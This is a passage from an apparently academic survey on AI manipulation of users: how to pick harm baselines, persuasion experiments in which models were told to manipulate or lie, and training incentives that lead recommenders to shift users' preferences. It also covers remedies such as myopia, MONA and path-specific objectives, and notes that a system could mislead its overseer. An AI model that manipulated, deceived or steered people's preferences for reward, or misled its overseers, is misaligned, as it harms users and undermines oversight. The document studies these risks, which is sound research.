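Richens and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of default action to whoever is asking about harm. Two of their cases show how this choice affects whether an action counts as harm. In the first, a doctor withholds a treatment that the guidelines require, and the patient dies. The natural default is giving that treatment, so the doctor harmed the patient. In the second, a passer-by with no duty of care leaves a patient untreated, and that patient also dies. The natural default here is no treatment, so the passer-by failed to help but did no harm. Although neither person treated the patient, the defaults differ because only the doctor had a duty to do so.

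Choosing a baseline can therefore involve a moral judgement, even when the result looks like a measurement. Suppose assistant B knows that the learner qualifies for a free version of the course but doesn't tell her. B has done no harm if the baseline is an assistant that volunteers nothing, but it has cost her the price of a subscription if the baseline is an assistant that tells customers about their options.

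*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) counts an outcome as harm only if it falls below a level called the default utility. Richens and colleagues object to fixed levels with the case of a lottery winner who loses half the jackpot to a thief. The winner is still rich, but the thief has surely done harm. Since the default utility may vary from case to case, a defender could set it at the full jackpot here. But that requires judging what the winner was entitled to keep, which is much the same problem as choosing a baseline.

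The simplest baseline for judging an AI system's influence is the person's earlier state. Suppose a woman starts using a news app in January, when she thinks her town's reservoir is nearly full and has no opinion about a planned bypass. By June she knows that the reservoir is at 40%, opposes the bypass and has stopped watering her lawn. Her beliefs, preferences and behaviour have all changed, largely because of the app. If any change is suspect, this app has done worse than one that showed her only celebrity gossip. Carroll and colleagues make this objection to the baseline with a similar example, and add that people change even when nobody manipulates them.

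Comparing against the earlier state can also miss manipulation, because some manipulation works by preventing change. The learner was a subscriber yesterday, and if the streak reply works she will still be one tomorrow, so the comparison shows no change. If we instead start from the moment she wrote in, when she meant to cancel, the reply did change something. But then the result depends on which moment we pick.

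Another possible baseline is life without the system. Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to estimate people's "natural shifts", meaning how their preferences would have developed without a recommender. This works better for the news reader, who would presumably have kept watering her lawn. But it compares the whole product with no product, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one tactic. A language app that guilt-trips its users may still be useful enough to leave them better off than they would be with no app. A company could then defend any tactic by pointing to the good that the rest of the product does.

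It is also hard to say what would happen without the system, since people would use something else. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, note that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so the effect of AI persuasion on citizens depends on whether it is better or worse than what it replaces. This comparison is a sensible way to decide whether a society should want such systems, but it is a weak excuse for a particular falsehood, because the listener could have had the same conversation without the falsehood.

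The remaining candidate is a neutral system with the same knowledge and skill but no stake in the person's choice. When the learner writes that she may cancel, it might tell her when her subscription would end and how to restart it. Comparing this reply with the streak reply separates the reply's effect from that of the rest of the app. However, someone has to decide what neutral means. A neutral assistant might or might not mention that she can pause her subscription, and either choice will affect how many people leave. Neutrality can also be the wrong standard. If a chatbot urged a man with chest pains to get help, one that calmly listed the possible causes would be a poor baseline for judging it.

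The best baseline for judging a single tactic is usually the same system without that tactic. For deciding whether to allow a whole product, a better baseline is what people would do without the product. A report of harm is incomplete unless it states which baseline was used.

### When the person approves of the change

So far *U* has stood for the person's own preferences, as if they were fixed, but an influence can change those too. Suppose a man rates an evening with friends at 8 and an evening with a companion app at 3. After six months with the app, he rates them at 4 and 7, and he spends most evenings with it. Each evening with the app instead of friends is a loss of 5 points by his old preferences and a gain of 3 by his new ones. The formula for harm uses the same *U* for both evenings, but it doesn't specify whether *U* should be his old preferences or his new ones.

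This is the endorsement problem. The man will sincerely say that he is glad he found the app, but we would expect him to say that if the app had changed what he cares about. His earlier preferences are not a neutral standard either. A teenager who thinks poetry is pointless and comes to love it through a good teacher could have the same numbers, and hardly anyone would let the teenager's earlier opinion decide whether the teacher did harm. Always judging by the old preferences would rule out personal growth, but always judging by the new ones would permit any change that was thorough enough.

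Approval is unreliable even where there is a fact to check. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Participants who heard arguments for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard arguments against it. Later corrections reversed the effect on belief, so participants' good opinion of the conversation did not show that they would have kept the belief if they had known more.

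One proposed answer is to count only informed endorsement. We would tell the man how the app learned what to say to him and how his social life has changed, and then ask whether he still approves. This would catch changes that depend on his not noticing them. But he would judge this information by his current preferences. If the app has made him care less about his friends, learning this will also bother him less. So this test is worst at detecting the most complete changes, which are the ones we most want to detect.

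Informing people before the influence avoids part of this difficulty, because they still have their old preferences. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested, with a smallest estimated reduction of 2 points. The researchers had chosen these issues because AI persuasion worked well on them. So some people resist an influence when they know about it in advance, but a warning might make them just as wary of a good teacher.

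Natural preference drift is a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. We would estimate how the man's preferences would have developed without the app and attribute only the difference to the app. This helps measure how much the app influenced him, and researchers have tried building such estimates into training. The objection is that natural drift has no special moral standing. Left alone, people drift into loneliness, prejudice and bad habits as well as out of them. A system that helped a lonely man make friends and one that cut him off from the friends he had would both move him far from his expected path.

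The last answer is a theory of legitimate value change, which would set conditions on how preferences may change. It might require that the man could see what was happening, heard reasons on both sides and was free to stop. These conditions would explain why the poetry teacher seems different from the companion app. But they concern process, so anyone who adopts them no longer judges by outcomes alone and must also deal with the disagreements about hidden influence, trickery and pressure. The conditions may also be too strict. Parents give children most of their values long before the children can weigh reasons for and against them, and few people think all of those values are illegitimate.

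None of these answers seems good enough to settle hard cases such as the companion app. An outcome criterion is easier to defend when everyone agrees which outcome is worse. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which strictly dominated the other, so no sensible investor would prefer the worse one. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose that fund by over 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, that share fell by almost 30 points. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's and disclosing the bank's interest did not reduce its influence. We can say that promoting the worse fund left people worse off without having to decide whether they would come to approve of their choice.

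### What Akbulut and colleagues measured

Akbulut and colleagues ran the largest study so far to measure both manipulative language and its effects on people. They carried out nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,590 were in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India.

Each participant first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they might rate their support for letting police use live facial recognition. In finance, participants divided a hypothetical sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, for example a sleeping tablet that works in 20 minutes but leaves some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects. About two thirds of the participants then talked to the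 model for at least five turns, and the rest read information cards. Afterwards everyone gave their view again and had the chance to act on it.

In both chat conditions, the researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as persuading the participant to favour the risky fund. In the "explicit steering" condition, they also told it to use specific manipulative cues. In the "non-explicit steering" condition, they did not mention these cues and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

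The cards were also one-sided. A participant might see three arguments for the risky fund and three against the steady one. The experiments therefore compare a one-sided conversation with one-sided reading. This is a fair test of what a chatbot adds to written arguments, but it doesn't measure how far the model moved people compared with a neutral source.

The researchers tested behaviour by offering participants one free action, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and one that involved money. Participants could donate part of a bonus to a campaign group, stake a bonus on their investment strategy, or give up a bonus for a trial of a supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

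The table gives, in order, the percentage of participants who showed each result after reading the cards, after talking to the model when it had only a covert goal, and after talking to it when it had instructions to manipulate. The first row covers people who started on the opposite side of the midpoint from the promoted side. The second covers people who started neutral or already on the promoted side.

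| Result | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | 31 / 46 / 49 | 35 / 62 / 65 | 46 / 41 / 55 |
| Moved at least halfway to the promoted extreme | 47 / 55 / 56 | 17 / 42 / 49 | 58 / 50 / 59 |
| Took the free step | 34 / 39 / 40 | 17 / 19 / 20 | 20 / 21 / 21 |
| Gave up or staked money | 12 / 15 / 15 | 52 / 60 / 62 | 10 / 10 / 11 |

The model was most effective in finance, where nearly two thirds of the people who initially favoured the other fund switched, compared with about a third of those who read the cards. It also led more people to stake their bonus. On public policy, it changed views and gained some petition signatures, but the increase in donations could have been due to chance. In health, it had no clear effect on behaviour, and when given only a covert goal, it strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest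 that the health cards may have been unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from other users. They also report that participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on health.

In the policy conversations, the language model checking for manipulative cues found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. The researchers also simulated conversations, with a language model playing the participant, and added a condition with instructions only to help the participant decide. In these simulations, cues appeared in 1.9% of replies with the instructions to help, 22.3% with a covert goal, and 64.5% with both a covert goal and instructions to manipulate. So a covert goal produced some manipulative language even without instructions to manipulate.

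Instructing the model to manipulate more than tripled the number of replies with cues, but success did not increase correspondingly. None of the four policy results differed significantly between the two chat conditions. Across all three domains, the instructions made a significant difference to three of the twelve results: both belief measures in health and the strengthening of preferences in finance. People were less likely to move towards the model's goal in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged some group or cast doubt on other sources of information.

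This is good evidence that counting cues is a poor substitute for measuring effects, but weaker evidence about whether the cues work. The model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, so guilt would be associated with failure even if it helped a little. The automatic judge was accurate on clear examples, but it agreed with human labellers on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult ones, and errors of that kind tend to hide real associations. Cue rates also come only from the policy experiments, so we don't know how often the model used cues in health, where the instructions to manipulate made the most difference.

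Participants' opinions of the model did not track the cues any better. On a five-point scale, people in the policy experiments rated its helpfulness at 4.24 when it had instructions to manipulate and 4.25 when it had only a covert goal, so a company that relied on satisfaction scores would have seen practically no difference. They did find the model slightly less balanced when it had instructions to manipulate, at 3.50 compared with 3.70.

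In health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely than those in Britain and the United States to take the offered steps, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. The researchers conclude that results from one country or subject may not hold in another. Anyone using an outcome criterion also has to decide which outcome counts, since an influence may be large by one measure and small by another.

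The experiments measured change, which is only a proxy for harm. A participant who moved from the steady fund to the risky one was not clearly worse off, and Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in such a study would be indefensible. The dominated fund used by Greubel and colleagues is a good way to identify a worse choice about money, but it has no obvious counterpart for votes or friendships.

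### Effect size and manipulation

A large change in people's opinions may not even be a warning sign of manipulation, since recent experiments on persuasion make it doubtful that manipulation is the main way to change minds. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy questions. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the first two of the four experiments, the AI systems moved agreement by 13.9 points on average, relative to a chat about something unrelated. Champion debaters moved it by 8.3 points, even though they chose the issues, were paid for time to research them and could win up to £1,000.

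The researchers had told the AI systems to persuade by providing information, and the volume of information seems to explain most of the systems' advantage. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since trained against it. Its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across groups of persuaders, both human and AI, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

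An AI system can have a very large effect by giving people a lot of relevant information, as honest persuasion is supposed to do, but not all of this persuasion should be called honest. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied, and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. The long, rapid replies may also have left them less time to think of objections. Persuasion that depends on making more claims than anyone can check is not obviously rational, even if the persuader believes every claim.

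In the final experiment, an AI system and professional fundraisers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7. If *U* counted only money, both would have harmed the donors, the AI about three times as much. If *U* includes what donors care about, the same increases may well leave them better off.

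When the researchers went back to participants in September 2026, most of the influence had faded. The AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and they could no longer detect any effect of human persuaders. They also could not detect an effect on new donations after about four and a half months. An evaluator who measures outcomes on the same day will therefore get a different answer from one who waits. Neither time is obviously the right one, because a belief that lasts an hour can still matter if the person signs a contract in that hour.

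*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the reverse case, in which covert influence had hardly any effect. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, but finished with a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

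The covert chatbot may have had few chances to argue for its position, since people presumably don't often ask a chatbot about economic policy. Its tiny effect therefore doesn't show that a covert argument is weaker, sentence for sentence. But if manipulation is defined as hidden influence, the covert chatbot was manipulative and the open conversation was not, even though the open conversation had a much larger effect. Ranking the two by how far they moved opinion would therefore get them the wrong way round.

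### Before release and in use

Before releasing a model, a company can measure what participants believe and choose soon after a conversation. It can vary the model's instructions, compare several baselines and include choices where one option is clearly worse. These tests are worth doing, and the experiments of Akbulut and Greubel show how. But they involve small sums of money and paid participants who have agreed to discuss a set topic. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of the persuasive power seen in such studies having an effect outside them. The eight-week experiment suggests one reason may be that people outside a study rarely sit through a conversation designed to persuade them.

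Other outcomes appear only after people have used a system for months. They include growing dependence on an AI companion, preferences that shift a little each week, and subscriptions that people forget they are paying for. Rare harms to especially vulnerable people are also easy to miss in a study of a few thousand volunteers, and no ethics board would let researchers recruit such people in order to harm them.

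A company can measure many of these outcomes after release by withholding a tactic from some users at random. When people write in to cancel, the language app could mention the streak in its replies to one group and not the other. A year later, it could compare how many in each group were still learning and how many were paying without opening the app. If 10% of the group without the streak message were paying without opening the app, compared with 11% of the group with it, the company would need about 15,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A popular app can easily find that many, but an outside researcher would need the company's help.

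The same data might help tell assistants A and B apart. The streak reply has the same effect on any one learner whichever assistant sends it, so an outcome criterion can't distinguish them from a single case. Over thousands of conversations, though, A should send it mostly to people who go on to benefit, and B to anyone who will keep paying because of it. If B's users did worse than A's, that would be evidence that the assistants optimize for different things, but it would come only after some of B's users had lost money.

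Failed attempts are a harder problem for outcome criteria. Suppose an assistant tells a lonely learner that its mascot will be heartbroken without her, and she laughs and cancels. She is no worse off than if she had received a neutral reply, so by this criterion nothing objectionable has happened. Richens and colleagues also define an action's expected harm, calculated before its outcome is known, which helps somewhat. The mascot line failed this time but might work on the next lonely person, so sending it carries some expected harm.

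An expected-harm criterion misses manipulation attempts that are unlikely to work on anybody. The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment moved opinion by about 1 point, and a similar one would probably do little better. If a political campaign had built it, most of us would still say the campaign had tried to manipulate everyone who used it. We would have to base that judgment on what the campaign built the chatbot to do, because it had almost no effect on the people who talked to it.

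## Incentives: what the training objective rewards

A failed attempt at manipulation may leave no effect to measure, even though the system's training may have rewarded successful manipulation. Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe manipulation that designers did not plan along four axes. Harm concerns outcomes, covertness concerns process, and incentives and intent concern the objective. A system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. Intent is harder to establish because it depends on what the system has learned.

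Engineers can often work out a system's incentives from the design of its training, before anyone has used the system. Carroll and colleagues expect a significant share of the manipulative behaviour that AI systems learn in practice to come from such incentives. But the reward alone doesn't determine the incentives. A system rewarded for clicks has little incentive to change people if it can hardly affect them, and the incentive also depends on how far into the future the training counts rewards.

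### Drawing the incentive

A causal influence diagram shows what a system can affect and what earns it reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses three kinds of node. A decision node is a choice the system makes, such as which post to show a reader. A utility node is the reward, such as a click. A structure node is any other relevant factor, such as the reader's opinions. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second, except that an arrow into a decision node shows what the system knows when it decides.

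A simple diagram of a news feed has two paths from a post to clicks. One is direct, because people click on what interests them. The other runs through the reader's opinions to her later clicks. If this second path exists, changing her opinions may be a way to get more clicks.

Everitt and colleagues call this an *instrumental control incentive*. To define it, they separate a decision's effect on one feature of the person from its other effects. Let *X* be the reader's opinions and *U* the total reward. Suppose that her opinions develop as they would have after some other post, *d*, while everything else about the situation stays the same. The system has an instrumental control incentive over *X* if, under every optimal policy, this changes the reward it can expect:

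expected *U*, with *X* as it would be after *d* ≠ expected *U*

They also prove a criterion that can be checked without numbers. A diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to the reward. A path shows only that an incentive is possible. Whether it exists and how strong it is depend on quantities that the diagram leaves out. A side effect that doesn't influence the reward creates no incentive. For example, a feed might make its readers gloomier, but if gloom had no effect on clicks, the feed would have no incentive to cause it.

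### One step and ten steps

Suppose a feed can show a reader two kinds of post, and its reward is the expected number of clicks. N is ordinary news from her town, which she clicks on 60% of the time and which doesn't change her. C is a frightening story about local crime. She clicks on the first one 50% of the time, but seeing it makes her anxious, and from then on she clicks on 90% of such stories.

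| Steps counted | N every time | C every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.6 |

Over one step, N earns more than C, 0.6 against 0.5. Over ten, N earns 10 × 0.6 = 6.0, while C earns 0.5 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.6. The posts and the reader are the same in every row, and only the number of clicks that count towards the reward changes. If C had left her calm, ten crime stories would have earned 5.0, less than N. The other 3.6 clicks come from making her anxious, and the objective rewards them.

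*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for simple models in which a person can change once and never change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, influencing the person is optimal over any sufficiently long period. In the example, these averages are 0.9 and 0.6, and a period of two steps is long enough.

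One way to remove the incentive is to stop changes in her opinions from affecting the reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the feed for predicted clicks, using a separately trained model of what the original reader would choose. C then scores 0.5 at every step, however anxious she becomes, so N outscores it by 6.0 to 5.0 over ten steps and by a similar proportion over a thousand. The feed still has an incentive to find posts she likes, but the model has to predict the choices of the reader as she was. A model trained on people who had already seen nine crime stories would bring back the 0.9, so they suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if it were offered on its own.

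### Shorter horizons

A cruder remedy is to make the system *myopic*, so that training counts only the next click. This removes the incentive for influence that takes several steps to produce a click, but some influence works immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later, and only a longer horizon would account for that loss. Carroll, Foote and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Shortening the horizon can therefore encourage clickbait while discouraging slower forms of influence. It also makes a system worse at any task where the benefits come later.

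Myopia is also hard to achieve. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish between incentives that are *present* and incentives that are *revealed* to a learner. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the learner would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training. On this account, making a feed myopic hides the incentive to make readers anxious but doesn't remove it, and a change in the training procedure can reveal it again.

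One experiment used a game that a learner plays against its own past self. Cooperating loses the learner half a point in the current round and gains it a full point in the next. A learner trained only on the current round's reward should never cooperate, and under ordinary training such learners almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side, regularly compares their results, and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners then often began to cooperate, although the reward for each round was unchanged. Those that had happened to cooperate were scoring higher as a result when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them. In a simulated news feed, the same outer loop made recommendations more accurate and made users' interests drift faster and further.

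A standard learning algorithm settled into cooperating in three of five runs, even with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the points earned by its earlier cooperation.

Companies routinely run outer loops of their own when they retrain and tune their systems and keep the versions that do best. Carroll and colleagues warned in 2023 that this might push systems with short-term objectives towards long-term manipulation. Suppose engineers train twenty versions of the news feed on the next click alone, and one happens to show new readers a few crime stories. It does slightly worse on the next click but much better on clicks per month. If the company chooses by clicks per month, it will release that version. An auditor who looked only at the training code would find a short-term objective.

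Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that none stays long enough to benefit from the changes it makes. The method worked well in the game but not in their simulated feed.

*MONA* (2025) keeps the optimization short but adds foresight from an overseer. The system's reward is the immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects. An editor overseeing the feed could reward it extra for a dull report on the council budget because readers will need it in May. A concealed ten-step plan would earn nothing extra, because the editor can't approve of a benefit he doesn't see. The feed could still earn reward by misleading the editor about a single post. *MONA* accepts this tradeoff, arguing that exploits completed in one step are easier to deal with than long ones.

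### Penalties for changing people

Another approach keeps the long horizon but penalizes the system for the changes it causes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model of how preferences change, using records of what people were shown and what they chose. With this model, they can simulate a new recommender before release. The simulation scores each choice a user makes by her current preferences, by her initial preferences, and by the preferences she would have developed with a random feed, which they call her "natural" preferences. The penalized recommender maximizes the sum of the three scores.

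They tested this on simulated users over ten steps. Compared with a recommender trained only for long-term engagement, the penalized one lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 and raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. The penalized system was trained to maximize the sum, so the separate scores are more informative. Judged by users' starting preferences, the unpenalized recommender's choices scored −0.08 and the penalized one's 6.21, so the unpenalized one had kept users engaged with things that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. A recommender trained entirely on the learned model of users did almost as well as the penalized one, with a sum of 15.52, which matters because no company can observe its users' preferences directly. However, the researchers built the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and real ones may not do so.

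In our example, equal weights would not be enough. Suppose the reader's natural preferences are the ones she started with. N scores 6.0 three times, which totals 18.0. C scores 8.6 by her current preferences and 5.0 by each of the other two, which totals 18.6, so the feed would still show her crime stories. N scores higher only if the weight on each of the two added scores exceeds 1.3. A penalty offsets the reward for influencing the reader but doesn't remove it, so the designers need to know roughly how much reward the influence brings before they can set the penalty high enough.

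The assumption about her natural preferences was also optimistic. A feed that chose between N and C by coin toss would show her at least one crime story within ten steps 1,023 times out of 1,024. If that feed defined her "natural" preferences, they would nearly always be anxious, and the penalty would partly reward the change it was meant to prevent.

Penalties can also discourage legitimate change. If she would have discovered gardening through the feed and loved it, the score based on her starting preferences rewards the feed for keeping gardening from her. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static, and they combine several scores partly to hedge against this. They also accept that their method will penalize some safe recommenders. A company using the method would have to accept that too, along with a loss of engagement, which was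 about 30% in the simulation.

### Protecting a delicate state

A penalty gives the system a new incentive concerning the reader's opinions. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to avoid giving it any such incentive. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberate action could easily cause harm through it. One of their examples is political beliefs. Few people would want a company to specify which beliefs its users should have, and a system with an incentive to change those beliefs could do a lot of damage.

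A path-specific objective leaves out any reward an action earns by changing the delicate state. The designers mark which parts of the diagram are delicate, choose a default way of acting, and estimate how the delicate parts would develop under it. They then score each action as if the delicate parts had developed that way, but let the action affect everything else. If the default is local news, the reader stays calm in the calculation whatever the feed shows her, and ten crime stories earn 5.0. Rewarding predicted clicks is a special case of this method.

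Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate scores the short way as if the path were still blocked, so it goes round and collects 1. But if the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short way.

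Farquhar and colleagues consider this sensible, because the agent adapts to changes it had no reason to cause. But it is a serious gap when the concern is manipulation, because much of what people call manipulation exploits a weakness that the manipulator did not create. A feed trained this way has no incentive to make a calm reader anxious, but if a burglary next door has already frightened her, it will show her crime stories because she now clicks on 90% of them. The man who got the alarm advertisement was already searching for burglaries when the company's system found him.

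The method also needs the delicate state to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They found that a recommender can fail this condition. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated feed, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. The drift continued, though, because the simulation assumes that people become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually caused more of it.

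Outside a simulation, designers would have to measure beliefs and moods and decide which of them are delicate. They also can't estimate the path-specific effect by experiment without further assumptions, except over a single step. This is because the effect combines the clicks that follow from one post with the opinions that would have followed from another, and nobody observes both in the same reader.

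### Whose preferences should count

Each of these remedies depends on which version of the reader judges the results. Carroll, Foote and colleagues make that choice explicit. The usual model of reinforcement learning has situations, actions, the probabilities of moving between situations, and a single reward function. To this they add the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers anything that affects her judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function, so two versions of the same person may rate the same post differently. The model is *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best according to every version of herself she could become.

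They then compare eight objectives that someone might give a system in such a world. The table applies these objectives to the news feed, treating click rates as ratings and assuming that the anxious reader would rate local news at only 0.2.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Choice over ten steps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hers at each moment | C, 8.6 to 6.0 | Pays for making her easier to satisfy |
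| Final | Hers at the end | C, 9.0 to 6.0 | Ignores everything she thought before |
| Initial | Hers at the start | N, 6.0 to 5.0 | Keeps her as she was, for good or ill |
| Natural shifts | Hers as they would have developed without the system | N, if she would have stayed calm | Can't aim for anything better than she would have become anyway |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at each moment, but the system may not alter how she develops | N, on the same condition | Often permits only inaction |
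| Myopic | Hers now, for the next step | N, 0.6 to 0.5 | Allows clickbait and weakens the system |
| Privileged | Those of one version chosen as correct | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version she could become | Depends on what inaction means | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on long-term engagement roughly follow the real-time objective. The final objective resembles training chatbots on people's ratings of finished replies. It is the most permissive of the eight objectives, and it favours C even when there is only one step, because an anxious reader looking back rates the story 0.9.

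The initial objective isn't safe, even though the system gains nothing from the reader's later approval. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. By his initial ratings, an AI assistant should motivate him to write, and it does. He comes to hate being a poet, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted it.

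Carroll, Foote and colleagues propose an objective called ParetoUD. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction by the system. From these policies, ParetoUD selects the ones that can't be improved for one version without making things worse for another. If inaction means an empty feed, ten crime stories qualify, because the calm reader rates them 5.0 in total and the anxious reader 9.0, and both prefer that to nothing. If inaction means local news, the crime stories don't qualify, because the calm reader rates local news higher, at 6.0, and the system can only show local news. Carroll, Foote and colleagues worry mostly about this second result, but the first seems just as damaging. Like any measure of harm, ParetoUD has the problem of choosing a baseline.

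They conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks rewarding undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no definitive answer to what is best for someone whose preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of what is best in such cases.

Later work extends the problem more than it solves it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats alignment as the control of changing preferences and proposes constraints such as limits on influence and the person's endorsement on reflection. It concedes that someone must still decide which changes are improvements. It also usefully suggests that requirements should scale with influence, so a companion used daily for years would face stricter ones than a tool used once. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers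 whole populations instead of one user and warns that systems strongly aligned to people's past preferences will fit worse and worse as society changes, much as the initial objective fails one person.

### Incentives without manipulation, and manipulation without incentives

An incentive to manipulate doesn't always lead to manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it. Duolingo's system used pre-written reminders, so it couldn't invent a new guilt trip, however much reward that would bring. Incentives set by a prompt are even weaker. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested language models in six tasks and found that incentives affected their behaviour when they were part of a task's structure, as in bargaining. Stating an incentive in the prompt had no such effect in a task where models sorted an inbox, as the researchers had predicted.

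A system can also manipulate someone without an incentive to do so. A language model trained only to predict text learns from novels, advertisements and break-up messages, and it may answer a departing user with a guilt trip because such scenes often continue that way. Its training rewarded accurate prediction, not effects on readers. The diagram would therefore contain no path through a person, but the user would receive the same message. Someone who cares only about the message's effect on her has no reason to examine the incentive.

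A diagram may not show an incentive that exists. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because he saw his friends in the photographs. A recommender that records only clicks can't distinguish them, and a diagram built from its records has no node for opinions, so it can't show an incentive to change them. The opinions still affect what each student clicks on next. In the paper's simulation of a political feed, a standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarize users with early recommendations, which made later ones more likely to succeed.

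The same problem arises with the language app. Suppose assistant B earns reward from renewals and has learned to mention the streak to lonely users. A modeller who includes "loneliness" as a node will find no incentive to influence it if the message makes nobody lonelier. One who includes "fear of losing the streak" will find an incentive, because the message affects renewals through that fear. A third might use a single node, "the user's decision to renew". Any reward for renewals depends on that decision, so every renewal message would look suspect, including one offering an honest price cut. Carroll and colleagues add that an AI system may not represent a person in any of these terms. Its planning might then not look like planning to influence her, even when it does influence her.

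A good tutor fails the test too. Suppose C is a hard grammar lesson and N is an easy vocabulary drill. A learner completes 60% of the drills and half of the first grammar lesson, but once she understands the grammar, she completes 90% of the lessons that build on it. These are the same numbers as before, so a tutor rewarded for completed lessons has the same incentive to change her as the feed had. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can describe influence that seems objectionable in one story and desirable in another. The remedies would also prevent the tutor from teaching grammar, since a myopic tutor would set vocabulary drills forever, and so would one whose objective treated the learner's knowledge of grammar as delicate.

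One response is to ask whether the learner agreed to the change. Carroll and colleagues note that people can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender to get them to study more mathematics. Consent helps distinguish the tutor, whose user signed up to learn grammar, from a system that makes people anxious about crime without their agreement. But a learner may ask an app to make her practise without agreeing to every method it might use.

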